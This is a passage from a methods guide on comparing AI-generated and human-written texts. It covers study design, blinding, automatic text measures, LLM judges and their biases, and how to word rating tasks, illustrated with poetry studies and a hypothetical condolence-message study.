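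Judges still preferred the human poems in 57% of comparisons, though they identified the source correctly only 50.2% of the time. Köbis and Mossink acknowledge that this setup favoured the model, so they used poems by professional poets in the second experiment. Judges then preferred the human poems in 64.9% of comparisons, even though the researchers had also switched to a larger version of GPT-2.

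Selection also matters for the human texts. Poets revise their work and editors choose what to publish, so comparing a published poem with a model's first attempt compares selected human work with unselected AI work. That can fairly test whether a model matches published poets, but not whether it matches people in general. For the condolence study, the human comparison group might be people who have recently written such a message. The researchers would need to report the writers' pay, time limit and instructions, and whether they could use AI.

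### When to match the texts

Matching texts on length, topic and formatting can remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure, so whether to match depends on where a difference comes from. If chatbot A writes about grandparents and chatbot B about children because the researchers gave them different situations, topic is a confounder (something other than the chatbot that could explain the result), and matching removes it. The same applies to length if only one chatbot had a word limit.

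Now suppose both chatbots receive the same prompt, and A writes 120 words while B writes 60. The difference in length comes from the chatbots, and it would also be present in the messages bereaved people receive. Some of A's warmth may come from the extra words, such as an offer of help. Length is then a mediator, a step through which the chatbot affects the rating, so matching the messages on length removes part of the effect. Asking both chatbots for 90 words tests only which is warmer at that length, which is useful if the messages have to fit on a card.

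Discarding pairs of unequal length is usually worse. It would keep A's unusually short messages and B's unusually long ones, so the sample would not be typical of either. It is better to run the main comparison at natural length and add a second one with a word limit. If the gap shrinks a lot under the limit, length probably explains much of it.

In the Czech study, the researchers cut each human poem partway through, had the model continue it, and compared the continuation with the stanza the poet had written next. This matched the subject and the opening but left the model free to choose the form. In one case the model continued free verse with conventional rhymes, a habit that would have been hidden if the researchers had required free verse.

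The researchers should keep headings and bullet points in the comparison if users will see them. If the company will paste the messages into plain emails, the researchers should strip the formatting from both.

### Porter and Machery's ten poems

Porter and Machery (2024) reported two preregistered experiments in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, leaving out each poet's most popular work. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five results for each. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations of that poet's work. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

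The second experiment used only ten of the 100 poems, five human and five AI. Porter and Machery asked 696 people to rate each poem on fourteen qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality, using seven-point scales. They told one group that human poets had written all the poems, told another that an AI program had, and told the third nothing about the author. The third group also guessed the source after rating each poem. Overall quality ratings were about one point higher for the AI poems, which also scored higher on every other quality except originality. The AI label lowered quality ratings by 0.81 points compared with the human label. Porter and Machery had predicted the label effect, but also that the true author would make no difference.

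Taking the first five outputs rules out hand-picking as an explanation for the results. The choice of human poems is a bigger problem, because raters read real poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky but imitations of five other poets. The two sets therefore differ in period and subject as well as author. Pairing each real poem with an imitation of the same poet would have removed some of this confounding.

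The computer scientist Ernest Davis examined all 100 poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He points out that most of the chosen poets did not write for mass appeal, and suggests that Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better. He agrees with Porter and Machery that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, but he objects to the word "indistinguishable" in their title. A simple rule about rhyme and stanza form separates the AI poems from the human ones with about 88% accuracy, and he expects that people would do very well after seeing five examples of each. The first experiment shows that untrained readers could not tell the poems apart, a narrower finding than Porter and Machery's title implies.

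Davis also found that one "AI" poem is a passage from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and that another begins with a whole stanza by Dickinson. A rule for selecting the first outputs generated should include a check for copied text.

### Beliefs about the author

Blind rating hides the author, but raters can still guess. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed data from the 230 people in Porter and Machery's unlabelled group, without preregistering the analysis. Each extra point a rater gave a poem for quality was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance that they called it human. The pattern was almost identical for AI and human poems, and it held after accounting for differences in how often each rater called poems human and how human each poem seemed to raters overall.

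Raters gave poems they believed to be human 0.89 points more than poems they believed to be AI, which is close to the 0.81-point effect of the labels. Porter and Machery assigned the labels at random, so the labels caused the 0.81-point difference, although the human label also named a famous poet. The 0.89-point difference is harder to interpret because raters formed those beliefs themselves. They may have liked a poem more because they thought a person wrote it, or concluded that a person wrote it because they liked it. They may also have wanted to give consistent answers. Chen and colleagues leave open whether belief affected ratings or ratings affected belief. Raters rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, but they may already have been thinking about authorship, because the consent page mentioned it and they knew after the first poem that the question would come up again.

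Raters' guesses about the source should have little net effect when they are right about half the time. As a rough estimate, suppose half the texts come from each source, raters guess correctly a share *a* of the time, and a guess affects ratings as much as a label does. The AI texts then lose (2*a* − 1) times the label effect. In the poetry experiment, the unlabelled group guessed correctly 47.3% of the time, so guessing would account for only about 0.04 points of the AI poems' 1.12-point lead in that group. If raters had guessed correctly 76% of the time, the AI poems would have lost about 0.42 points.

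Researchers have to check whether blinding worked, because readers can sometimes tell AI text from human text. Participants in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* did so with 76% accuracy when judging answers to open-ended questions. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), by contrast, 50 readers labelled AI poems human 52% of the time and human poems 54%, so they were close to guessing.

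The best time to check whether participants suspect AI is after all the ratings, without mentioning AI first. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared the quality of moral judgments before anyone told them that a computer had written some. When the researchers then asked who had written them, only seven people (2.5%) suggested AI. People may be more suspicious now. Researchers can report the ratings separately for those who guessed correctly, but they should be careful about adjusting for the guesses, since liking a text may have influenced the guess.

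Researchers can also remove phrases in which a chatbot identifies itself, and keep writers from rating their own work, as in the fiction study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. LLM judges need blinding too, because the models tested in *The human-authorship halo* showed a label bias of 25.8 percentage points. In the condolence study, both sources are chatbots, so suspecting that a text is AI-generated would not favour either one, but some raters may recognise the style of a chatbot they already like.

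### Ten poems or ten thousand paragraphs

Röttger and colleagues used far more texts than Porter and Machery. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three propositions as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models then wrote a paragraph from one of these inputs, and the participant could edit the model's paragraph. This produced 10,008 paragraphs, counting edited and unedited AI versions separately. Another 10,017 people rated them on 29 attributes, with no mention of AI.

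Each comparison involves the same person's opinion on the same proposition, so the texts are closely matched. The AI doesn't have to imitate that person's style, because the researchers wanted to measure the differences in style. On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative, and made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The effects were smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph.

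The main analysis also leaves out the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph. This exclusion fits the analysis's question, because people would be unlikely to send the AI version in those cases. The results held with these cases included.

Each paragraph had about ten readers, while each of Porter and Machery's ten poems had 696. The ratings of those ten poems are therefore very precise, but five texts per source are a weak basis for claims about AI poetry in general, however many people rate them. The larger paragraph study supports a broader conclusion, though only about political writing in Britain.

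### How quickly results age

People identified randomly chosen GPT-2 poems 65.5% of the time in Köbis and Mossink's experiment. Four years later, Porter and Machery's readers were right less than 50% of the time with ChatGPT 3.5 poems. The poems and tasks differed, so the newer model may not explain the whole change, but both results are too old to be quoted as facts about AI poetry today. Readers change too, and Porter and Machery expected ideas of what "sounds human" to shift as people saw more AI text.

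Even recent studies can contain old text. Röttger and colleagues collected their main set of paragraphs in June and July 2025 from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o. In June 2026 they used some of the same paragraphs and found that AI help made writers more trusted and more persuasive, but those results apply to models that were already a year old.

Using several models reduces the risk that a result reflects only one of them. The average size of the effects was nearly identical for the three models (8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points), so the pattern is probably not specific to one company's product. It could still change with the next generation of models. Researchers can make it cheaper to repeat the experiment with newer models by publishing the prompts, the selection rule and the human texts, so that others can generate new AI texts in the same way and pay only for new ratings.

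## What programs can measure in a text and what they miss

The researchers in the condolence study can use a program to measure all 80 messages in seconds, before recruiting any raters. The common measures differ in the inputs they require and the kinds of score they produce.

| Measure | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | One text | The share of its words that are distinct, from 0 to 1 |
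| ROUGE-L | A text and a human-written reference | Overlap in wording, from 0 to 1 |
| Embedding similarity | Two texts | Similarity of meaning, from −1 to 1 |
| Readability | One text | Usually a school grade |
| Perplexity | One text and a language model | How unpredictable the text is, from 1 upwards |
| AI detector | One text | How likely it is that AI wrote the text |
| LLM judge | One or more texts, instructions, sometimes a scoring guide or reference | A score, a choice or a ranking, often with reasons |

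### How the measures work

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. A 60-word message with 45 distinct words scores 45/60 = 0.75, and a 120-word message with 78 distinct words scores 0.65. The second writer may not have a smaller vocabulary, because longer texts repeat words like "the" and "you" more often. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used a version that adjusts for length. It divides the number of distinct words, N, by the number expected if someone drew all C words of the text at random from a vocabulary of V words:

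adjusted variety = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

They describe this score as independent of length, but the adjustment barely changes the scores of short texts. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the expected numbers for the two messages are 59.9 and 119.8, so the scores are still 0.75 and 0.65. The expected numbers are this high because random draws from a large vocabulary rarely repeat a word, whereas real English repeats common words constantly. Comparing only the first 60 words of each message would be fairer.

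ROUGE-L compares a text with a reference by finding the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with or without gaps. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2L/(m + n). Suppose the reference is "I am so sorry for the loss of your father". The sentence "I am so sorry about the loss of your files" shares eight words with it in order and scores 16/20 = 0.80. "Your dad was a wonderful man and we will miss him" shares only "your" and scores 2/21 = 0.10. ROUGE was designed for summaries, where wording varies less, but Gehrmann and colleagues cite a study of news summaries in which ROUGE scores did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of content or language.

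Embeddings avoid some of this dependence on exact wording. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The score works well for "dad" and "father" but can miss a small word that changes the claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models change a few words in scientific findings to make them sound more or less certain. The median similarity between the original and edited versions stayed close to 1. The team took this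 as a sign that the rest of the meaning was intact, but it also means the score hardly changes when certainty does.

Readability formulas such as Flesch–Kincaid use only average sentence length and average syllables per word. They can identify a message that is too bureaucratic, but shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts each word from the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely words. AI text tends to be predictable, so some AI detectors rely on statistics like perplexity, while others are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. A detector's score shows how much a text resembles the AI text its developers had, which may not include text from the newest models. Conventional human writing, probably including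 most condolence messages, is predictable too. The rhyme-and-stanza rule that Davis applied to ChatGPT's poems is a very simple detector, and it would fail on an AI poem in free verse. Even an accurate detector can't show which of two chatbots is warmer.

LLM judges are the most flexible of these tools because researchers can describe the attribute in ordinary language. Dhar and colleagues note in their review that the judges' verdicts can depend on which text comes first and which is longer. Running each comparison in both orders deals with the effect of order but not the effect of length.

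Apart from LLM judges, these measures correlate only weakly with people's judgments of creative writing. Tutone and colleagues collected 441 evaluations of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by AI, and compared them with seven text measures. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording does not already appear on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity. Each story had only about two ratings, so the human averages were noisy and the true correlations are probably somewhat stronger, but not by enough to make the Creativity Index useful for predicting those ratings.

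### Why some attributes resist measurement

Some attributes, such as how funny a joke is, depend on the reader's response, and readers often disagree. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes without knowing the source, and all three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs. They would have agreed on about 25% by tossing coins. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so agreement would be higher for an ordinary mix of jokes, but many of these pairs had no shared verdict for a program to match.

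Good creative texts vary too much for any one of them to serve as a reference, and close overlap with an excellent story would suggest copying rather than creativity. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts written by 20 models and graded by trained annotators. In the English pairs, the standard deviation of length was about three times as large among the preferred texts as among the rejected ones. Length is only one property, but the pattern fits the idea that only weak texts follow a template.

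Other attributes depend on context or on the whole text. For example, readers can't judge whether a literature review is well organised from a single sentence. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated 0.55 with experts' scores for coverage, which mostly requires checking whether the expected papers are included. The judge did worse on structure and on whether the evidence supported the claims.

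Finally, a program may measure a surface feature, such as length, instead of the intended attribute, and writers can inflate that feature. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories from a Reddit writing forum and treated the one with more upvotes as better. Before the lengths were balanced, the longer story had more upvotes in 65% of pairs. A model trained on the unbalanced pairs chose the longer story in most cases, so padding would have raised a story's score. Human raters can also mistake length for quality, so a program that agrees with them may still have this problem.

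### Checking a measure against people

Researchers can't assume that a measure captures an attribute just because its name matches. Belem and colleagues show how to check this in their study of whether models change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but a model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

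The team first built test cases with known answers by having two models edit 400 scientific findings to sound more certain, less certain or about the same, with as few changes as possible. Measures that scored each text separately did badly on these cases. Existing classifiers detected decreases in certainty but few increases, partly because their scores were already close to the maximum. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. A small GPT model prompted to score certainty from 0 to 1 had the same problem.

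Comparing the two texts directly worked much better. GPT-5.4 mini had to reason about both texts and then pick the one that sounded more certain, once with the texts in each order. It correctly identified 99 of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It also classified 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain as different in certainty.

For the comparison with people, the team then recruited 138 participants on Prolific and excluded nine under rules set in advance. Each of the other 129 compared 20 pairs of texts, from a set of 240, on a five-point scale. The team used Kendall's tau to measure how well each person's answers matched the average answer of the others. This statistic is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

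The average person scored 0.34 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.47, so the model predicted the group's opinion better than a typical member did. That is a modest standard, because people agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.25). The result supports replacing one rater with the model, but not the whole group.

With this measure, Belem and colleagues found that five models changed the certainty of 30% to 49% of sentences on average, and up to 75% when rewriting scientific findings as news. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The high rates are well above the 13% false-alarm rate in the test cases, but the lowest, 11% and 12.5% for two small GPT models on radiology sentences, could be mostly errors by the judge.

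A validation also applies only to the kind of text it used. Belem and colleagues validated their measure on single sentences that made the same claim. They later extended it to whole abstracts and medical reports without a comparable test on people, and they call those results initial evidence. For the condolence study, a program that rates warmth would need to be tested on condolence messages, each rated by enough people to give a stable average. If the researchers then used the program on unrated messages, they could correct its average statistically.

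### Single texts and system averages

The right validation also depends on whether researchers want to judge individual texts or compare systems. In machine translation, the standard measure for years was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Gehrmann and colleagues report that Ehud Reiter reviewed the evidence on BLEU in 2018 and concluded that it was useful for diagnosing translation systems during development, but not for other tasks or for scoring individual texts. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports a similar weakness in LLM judges, whose ratings correlate highly with people's when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories.

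Averaging explains the difference. Suppose every message from chatbot A is 0.4 points warmer than every message from chatbot B, and a judge's score for each message has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the judge scores one message from each chatbot, A's score will be higher 61% of the time. If it scores 40 messages from each, A's average will be higher 96% of the time.

Averaging does not remove bias, though, and when bias produces the wrong answer, more texts make that answer look more certain. If the same judge also adds half a point to everything B writes, A will come out ahead only 33% of the time with 40 messages each, and 8% of the time with 400.

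LLM judges may agree with each other because they share a bias. In a 2026 study, four LLM judges agreed on 88.9% of relative rankings of translation systems, while Kendall's tau between their scores for single texts ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. The study, *Better Literary Translation*, presents this as evidence that its evaluation is reliable, but it compared the judges with each other, not with people.

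### How well LLM judges do

Early language models agreed with experts about literary quality little more often than expected by chance. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), creative writing experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 48 stories, such as whether the ending worked. The experts' average agreement with one another was 0.41 on kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 answered the same questions, and their average agreement with the expert majority was between −0.006 and 0.035.

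Later judges have done better on some tests. Fein and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more popular Reddit story 73% of the time, and models they trained for the task reached 78%. But the 14 judges in *Beyond Correctness* averaged 53.9%, when guessing would give 50%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a sample of the same pairs. GPT-5.2 chose the preferred text 53% of the time, or 57% with a scoring guide, and Qwen3-32B reached 64%.

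The choice of pairs probably explains much of the gap between these benchmarks. The Reddit pairs were human stories with a clear difference in popularity. *Beyond Correctness* used AI texts and removed those with obvious errors, which took away the easiest clues. One model trained to reason before scoring still reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so the annotators' preferences were partly predictable.

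The result closest to the condolence study comes from a 2024 study of psychological depth in stories, described in the survey of story-writing research. LLM ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.51 on average and 0.68 for empathy, which is also fairly encouraging.

AI judges have trouble rating creativity on a scale. Tutone and colleagues' judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so its scores could not distinguish between them. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), the scores were too low. Only 3 of 150 creative plots got at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. None of the 150 uncreative plots did, so the judge may have ranked the plots better than this cut-off suggests. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that every judge that had been trained to act as an assistant failed a basic competence check when asked which story was "more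 creative", while both raw language models, which had not had this training, passed. But in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings closely matched people's on originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration.

The evidence on humour is also mixed. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly predicted the order of strong, middling and weak answers 51% to 54% of the time. They also gave high scores to answers unrelated to the prompt, but people found those answers not at all funny.

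The judge in *HumorGen* matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs, which the paper calls well above chance. With only 60 pairs, random guessing would do at least that well about 12% of the time. *HumorRank* (2026) found no significant difference between human–judge and human–human agreement, but with 90 pairs and three people, it could have missed a large difference.

Judges are more reliable on whether a joke is acceptable. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), their ratings of acceptability and social sensitivity agreed well with expert annotators' ratings (kappas of 0.60 to 0.85).

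### The bias towards AI text

Many automated judges favour AI writing, which is the most serious problem for comparisons between human and AI writing. The experts in *LitReview Arena* ranked human drafts first, but the automated judge gave human drafts an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. A 400-point Elo gap means odds of ten to one, so this judge would almost never choose a human draft over one by GPT-5.2.

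In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama's scores favoured the AI stories on all 11 attributes, while people's ratings of the AI and human stories differed significantly on only two. That contrast may be overstated, because most of the raters were native Italian speakers and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who read a human story in Italian was reading AI wording.

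GPT-4o, the other judge tested in the study of Persian literary texts, also tended to score AI texts above human ones. The cause is unclear. Training might make models prefer the predictable prose they write, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this and found that training barely changed models' preferences as judges, even though it made their writing more predictable. The paper also cites evidence that judges favour models related to them, so the condolence researchers should avoid a judge from the company behind either chatbot.

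Whether an automated judge agrees with people depends on which people it is compared with. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 expert writers and 131 ordinary readers compared human and AI imitations of well-known authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, the experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases, while the ordinary readers preferred the AI version. No judge could match both groups, so researchers who validate a judge should report whose judgments they used.

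### Which attributes will always need readers

Some of these failures come from the limits of current tools. An informed reader can point to evidence in the text for how certain a sentence sounds or how well a review is organised. A better model could therefore assess both as well as people do, and GPT-5.4 mini may already do so for certainty in single sentences.

Other attributes are defined by their effects on human readers. A persuasive message changes people's minds, and a comforting one makes a grieving person feel better. A model may forecast these effects accurately, but researchers can only find out by comparing its forecasts with the responses of real readers. They would have to repeat the comparison when the texts or the audience changed.

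Many attributes can be defined either as a property of the text or as an effect on the reader. "Warm" might mean that a message expresses care for the reader, which a well-validated judge could largely assess, or that the reader feels cared for, which only readers can report. The researchers need to choose a definition in the preregistration because it determines what a program can measure and what to ask the raters.

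## Designing the rating task

The wording of the question raters see and the form of the answer determine what a study measures, regardless of what researchers call the attribute in their paper.

### Naming the attribute

Researchers often use one word for several qualities. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations, published at two text-generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single attributes, under 204 names. After comparing the definitions and questions, the team concluded that these names covered only 71 distinct attributes. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings, "readability" had ten and "coherence" had eight.

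Readers of those papers had little chance of noticing, because the papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and left out the question that raters answered for 311. The team also found 50 questions that combined two or more attributes, such as how grammatical and readable a text was. Someone who finds a text grammatical but hard to read has no good answer to that question, and raters will weigh the two parts differently.

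The figure of 71 is approximate. When the researchers tested whether they agreed on which attribute an evaluation measured, agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.12 and 0.25), partly because the papers left out so much detail.

Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, expanded this work into a standard list of 111 attributes, each with a definition and sample questions. To show why a standard list is needed, they cite three papers from 2020 that all reported "fluency". One gave no real definition, another defined it as correct grammar, and the third as correct grammar plus correct logic. A text with perfect grammar and no logic would score well in the second paper and badly in the third. Yang and colleagues found 7,418 different wordings of evaluation criteria in papers from 2020 to 2025, though many are probably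 small variations.

Every definition on the list completes the phrase "A better system...", so researchers have to say what counts as better. Two of the templates suit warmth. One describes how the writer comes across to an observer, which fits "warm" meaning that the text expresses care. The other describes the text's effect on the reader's emotions, which fits "warm" meaning that the reader feels cared for. The condolence researchers have to choose between these two meanings.

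Belz and colleagues distinguish attributes where one end of the scale is always better, such as spelling accuracy, from features where the better end depends on how the text will be used. Warmth is a feature, because a condolence message from a company the bereaved person barely knows can be too intimate. Researchers studying such messages should also ask raters about appropriateness.

### Wording the question

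The question in the condolence study's registration form is too vague. The researchers could improve it before they submit the form:

- **Vague:** How warm is this message? (1 = not at all, 7 = extremely)
- **Improved:** A woman's father died last week, and a colleague sends her this message. How much does the writer seem to care about her? (1 = not at all, 4 = moderately, 7 = very much)

Raters who see the vague version might judge politeness, emotional intensity or whether they would like to get such a message themselves. The improved version gives them a situation, a reader and a single attribute, but it still measures only how caring the writer seems. Asking how comforted the woman would feel wouldn't solve this, because raters would be guessing at a stranger's feelings. In a pilot, researchers can have around ten people explain the question in their own words, and rewrite the question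 if the explanations differ.

Everyday wording also helps. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied answers to search queries written from retrieved web passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) when a model does the writing. People wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half. To measure "logical coherence", they asked workers which of two answers was easier to follow. Raters can point to an extra detail in a text more easily than to a consistent style. Workers agreed most about which answer covered more aspects of the topic or went into more detail (alpha of 0.28 for both), and least about which had a more consistent style (0.11).

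Researchers who don't know which attributes matter can derive them from raters' answers. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues did this for machine translations and automatic summaries in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026). For each task, they began with about 40 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as simple–complicated, and cut them to about 20 after a pilot. In the main experiments, 350 people rated translations and 425 rated summaries by placing each text on a seven-point scale between the adjectives in each pair.

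The team then used factor analysis, which groups scales whose ratings rise and fall together. This left eight adjective pairs in four groups for each task. The team named the groups precision, complexity, grammaticality and transparency for translations, and linguistic logic, complexity, clarity and predictability for summaries. In a second experiment, the team used only one adjective pair from each group and got similar results, with correlations of around 0.8. Later studies can therefore ask four questions per text instead of 20.

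Only complexity appeared in both tasks, so the groups would probably not transfer to condolence messages. The groups also depend on the adjectives and texts the researchers chose. They picked adjectives to match common errors and texts to show a range of those errors. A condolence version would be exploratory and might start with pairs like sincere–formulaic.

### Ratings, choices and effects on the reader

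Researchers can ask people to rate texts one at a time, ask them to choose between two, or measure how reading a text affects them.

| Method | What it yields | What it hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating single texts | A level for each text and the size of the gap | Small differences, if raters use the scale differently | When it matters how good the texts are, or there are many conditions |
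| Choosing between two texts | How often people favour each text | Whether either text is good, and how far apart they are | When comparing a few similar conditions |
| Measuring the effect on readers | A change in opinion, feeling or behaviour | Which property of the text caused the change | When the claim is about what the text does to people |

Gienapp and colleagues collected 47,320 choices from 420 Prolific workers, with five workers answering seven questions about each of 1,352 pairs of answers. The whole judging study, including pilots, cost about $3,700. Agreement was low at first, with an average alpha of 0.19, but rose to 0.41 after the team removed roughly the least reliable quarter of workers. In a smaller test, workers rated single answers on a four-point scale, and agreement after the same correction was only 0.21.

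This is good evidence for using choices, but it has two weaknesses. The software estimated workers' reliability from the pattern of their answers, so removing the outliers was bound to raise agreement. The single-rating test covered only 47 answers. An average over many raters can also be precise even when individuals disagree, so agreement isn't the only goal.

The number of choices raters must make grows quickly with the number of texts to compare, because *n* texts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Six answers to one query make 15 pairs, and 20 answers make 190. The condolence study needs only one pair for each of its 40 situations. If its 400 raters each read their ten messages as five pairs, they would make 2,000 choices, or 50 per situation, for the same amount of reading.

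The company would learn less about the size of the difference, though. If 70% of raters choose chatbot A's messages, A might be much warmer, or just slightly warmer in a way that most people notice. Both chatbots might also be cold. Gienapp and colleagues turned the choices into grades from 1 to 6, but these only rank the six answers to a query against one another, so even an answer graded 6 could be bad.

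Raters should usually be able to declare a tie. In about a fifth of the pairs, the five workers did not reach a majority on most of the questions. Three members of the research team then judged 30 of these pairs and also disagreed, but they chose the neutral option more often than the workers did. If two messages are nearly identical, forced choices are close to random and can look like real disagreement about quality.

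To measure how much a text persuades people, researchers can ask their opinion before and after they read it, and compare the change with that in a control group that reads something unrelated. Suppose average support for a policy rises from 50 to 56 out of 100 among the readers and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points. Researchers can skip the question before reading if they assign people to groups at random, but they will usually need more participants.

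### Four biases and how to reduce them

**Order.** Raters may favour the text they read first, or read less closely as they tire. Suppose 55% of raters would choose chatbot A if order had no effect, and coming first gives either chatbot an extra 10 percentage points. A would get 65% if it always came first and 45% if it always came second. Showing each order half the time brings A's average back to 55%. Researchers should also shuffle the pairs so that tiredness affects them all equally.

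Gienapp and colleagues showed some pairs of texts in both orders and found that workers agreed about as much across the two orders as within each order. Agreement was also no lower in the second half of the questionnaire, which took 25 minutes on average. Both results suggest that order effects were small, but counting how often workers chose the first text would have been a more direct test.

**Uneven use of the scale.** Some people rarely give less than a 5, while others rarely give more than a 4. Suppose one rater would give chatbot A's message a 6 and B's a 5, and another would give them a 3 and a 2. Both think A is one point warmer, but if the generous rater sees only B and the strict rater sees only A, B will appear two points warmer. Having every rater judge both chatbots, as the condolence study does, largely removes this problem. Labelling several points on the scale and showing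 a practice message can also help.

The steps on a rating scale may not be equal. Moving from 6 to 7 might take a much bigger improvement than moving from 4 to 5. Researchers can check whether this matters by repeating the analysis with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the scores without assuming equal steps.

The halo effect occurs when a reader's general impression of a text affects their ratings of its specific qualities. It may partly explain why readers in Porter and Machery's experiment rated the AI poems higher on 13 of 14 qualities. In the German study, one group of adjectives accounted for over half of the variation in ratings for each task, as we would expect if a general impression strongly influenced the ratings. But some qualities do occur together, so a correlation alone does not prove a halo effect. Gienapp and colleagues found correlations of 0.18 to 0.57 (Kendall's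 tau) between ratings on their seven questions, low enough to suggest that workers were not just repeating one overall judgment.

The most reliable remedy is to ask different people about different attributes. In the condolence study, 200 raters could judge warmth and another 200 sincerity, though each average would be less precise. An option that needs fewer raters is to ask about warmth first for every message, so that the answers to later questions about that message can't directly influence the warmth rating.

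**Guessing the purpose.** People who work out what a study is testing may give the answers they think the researchers want. Blind rating limits this problem in the condolence study, because raters who guess that the company prefers chatbot A still don't know which messages A wrote. The risk is greater in a persuasion study, where asking for the same opinion before and after a text makes the purpose obvious. Researchers can hide the key question among unrelated ones or ask it only after the text.

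A neutral description of the task helps too. Pham and colleagues told participants that the texts might contain errors, but not that machines had produced them. Researchers can also ask at the end what people thought the study was about, and preregister a rule for what counts as a correct guess, as with guesses about the author.

### Rewarding surface features

Raters may judge a text by its surface even when the question is clear. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo compared people's overall scores for AI answers with the specific errors in those answers, and found that people gave too little weight to factual errors when scoring. They also instructed models to write more or less assertively. People noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers, so even a direct question about accuracy partly measured tone.

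In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji planted flaws in answers written by GPT-4. Some answers contained false statements, while others were short or had the kind of grammatical mistakes that language learners make. Judges rated the answers with false statements above the short or ungrammatical ones. Wu and Aji then tried separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved the judgments of language models but made no significant difference to those of crowd workers. Separate scores are of limited use if raters don't know the facts and don't look them up.

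The models in both studies are long out of date, but the bias is in the people judging them, and newer work also suggests that presentation matters. Gienapp and colleagues had each query answered as a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. Lists averaged an overall grade of 4.1, against 3.4 for essays and 3.1 for news articles. But lists may simply be more useful to someone searching for information, and GPT-4o's lists drew on more sources than its other answers.

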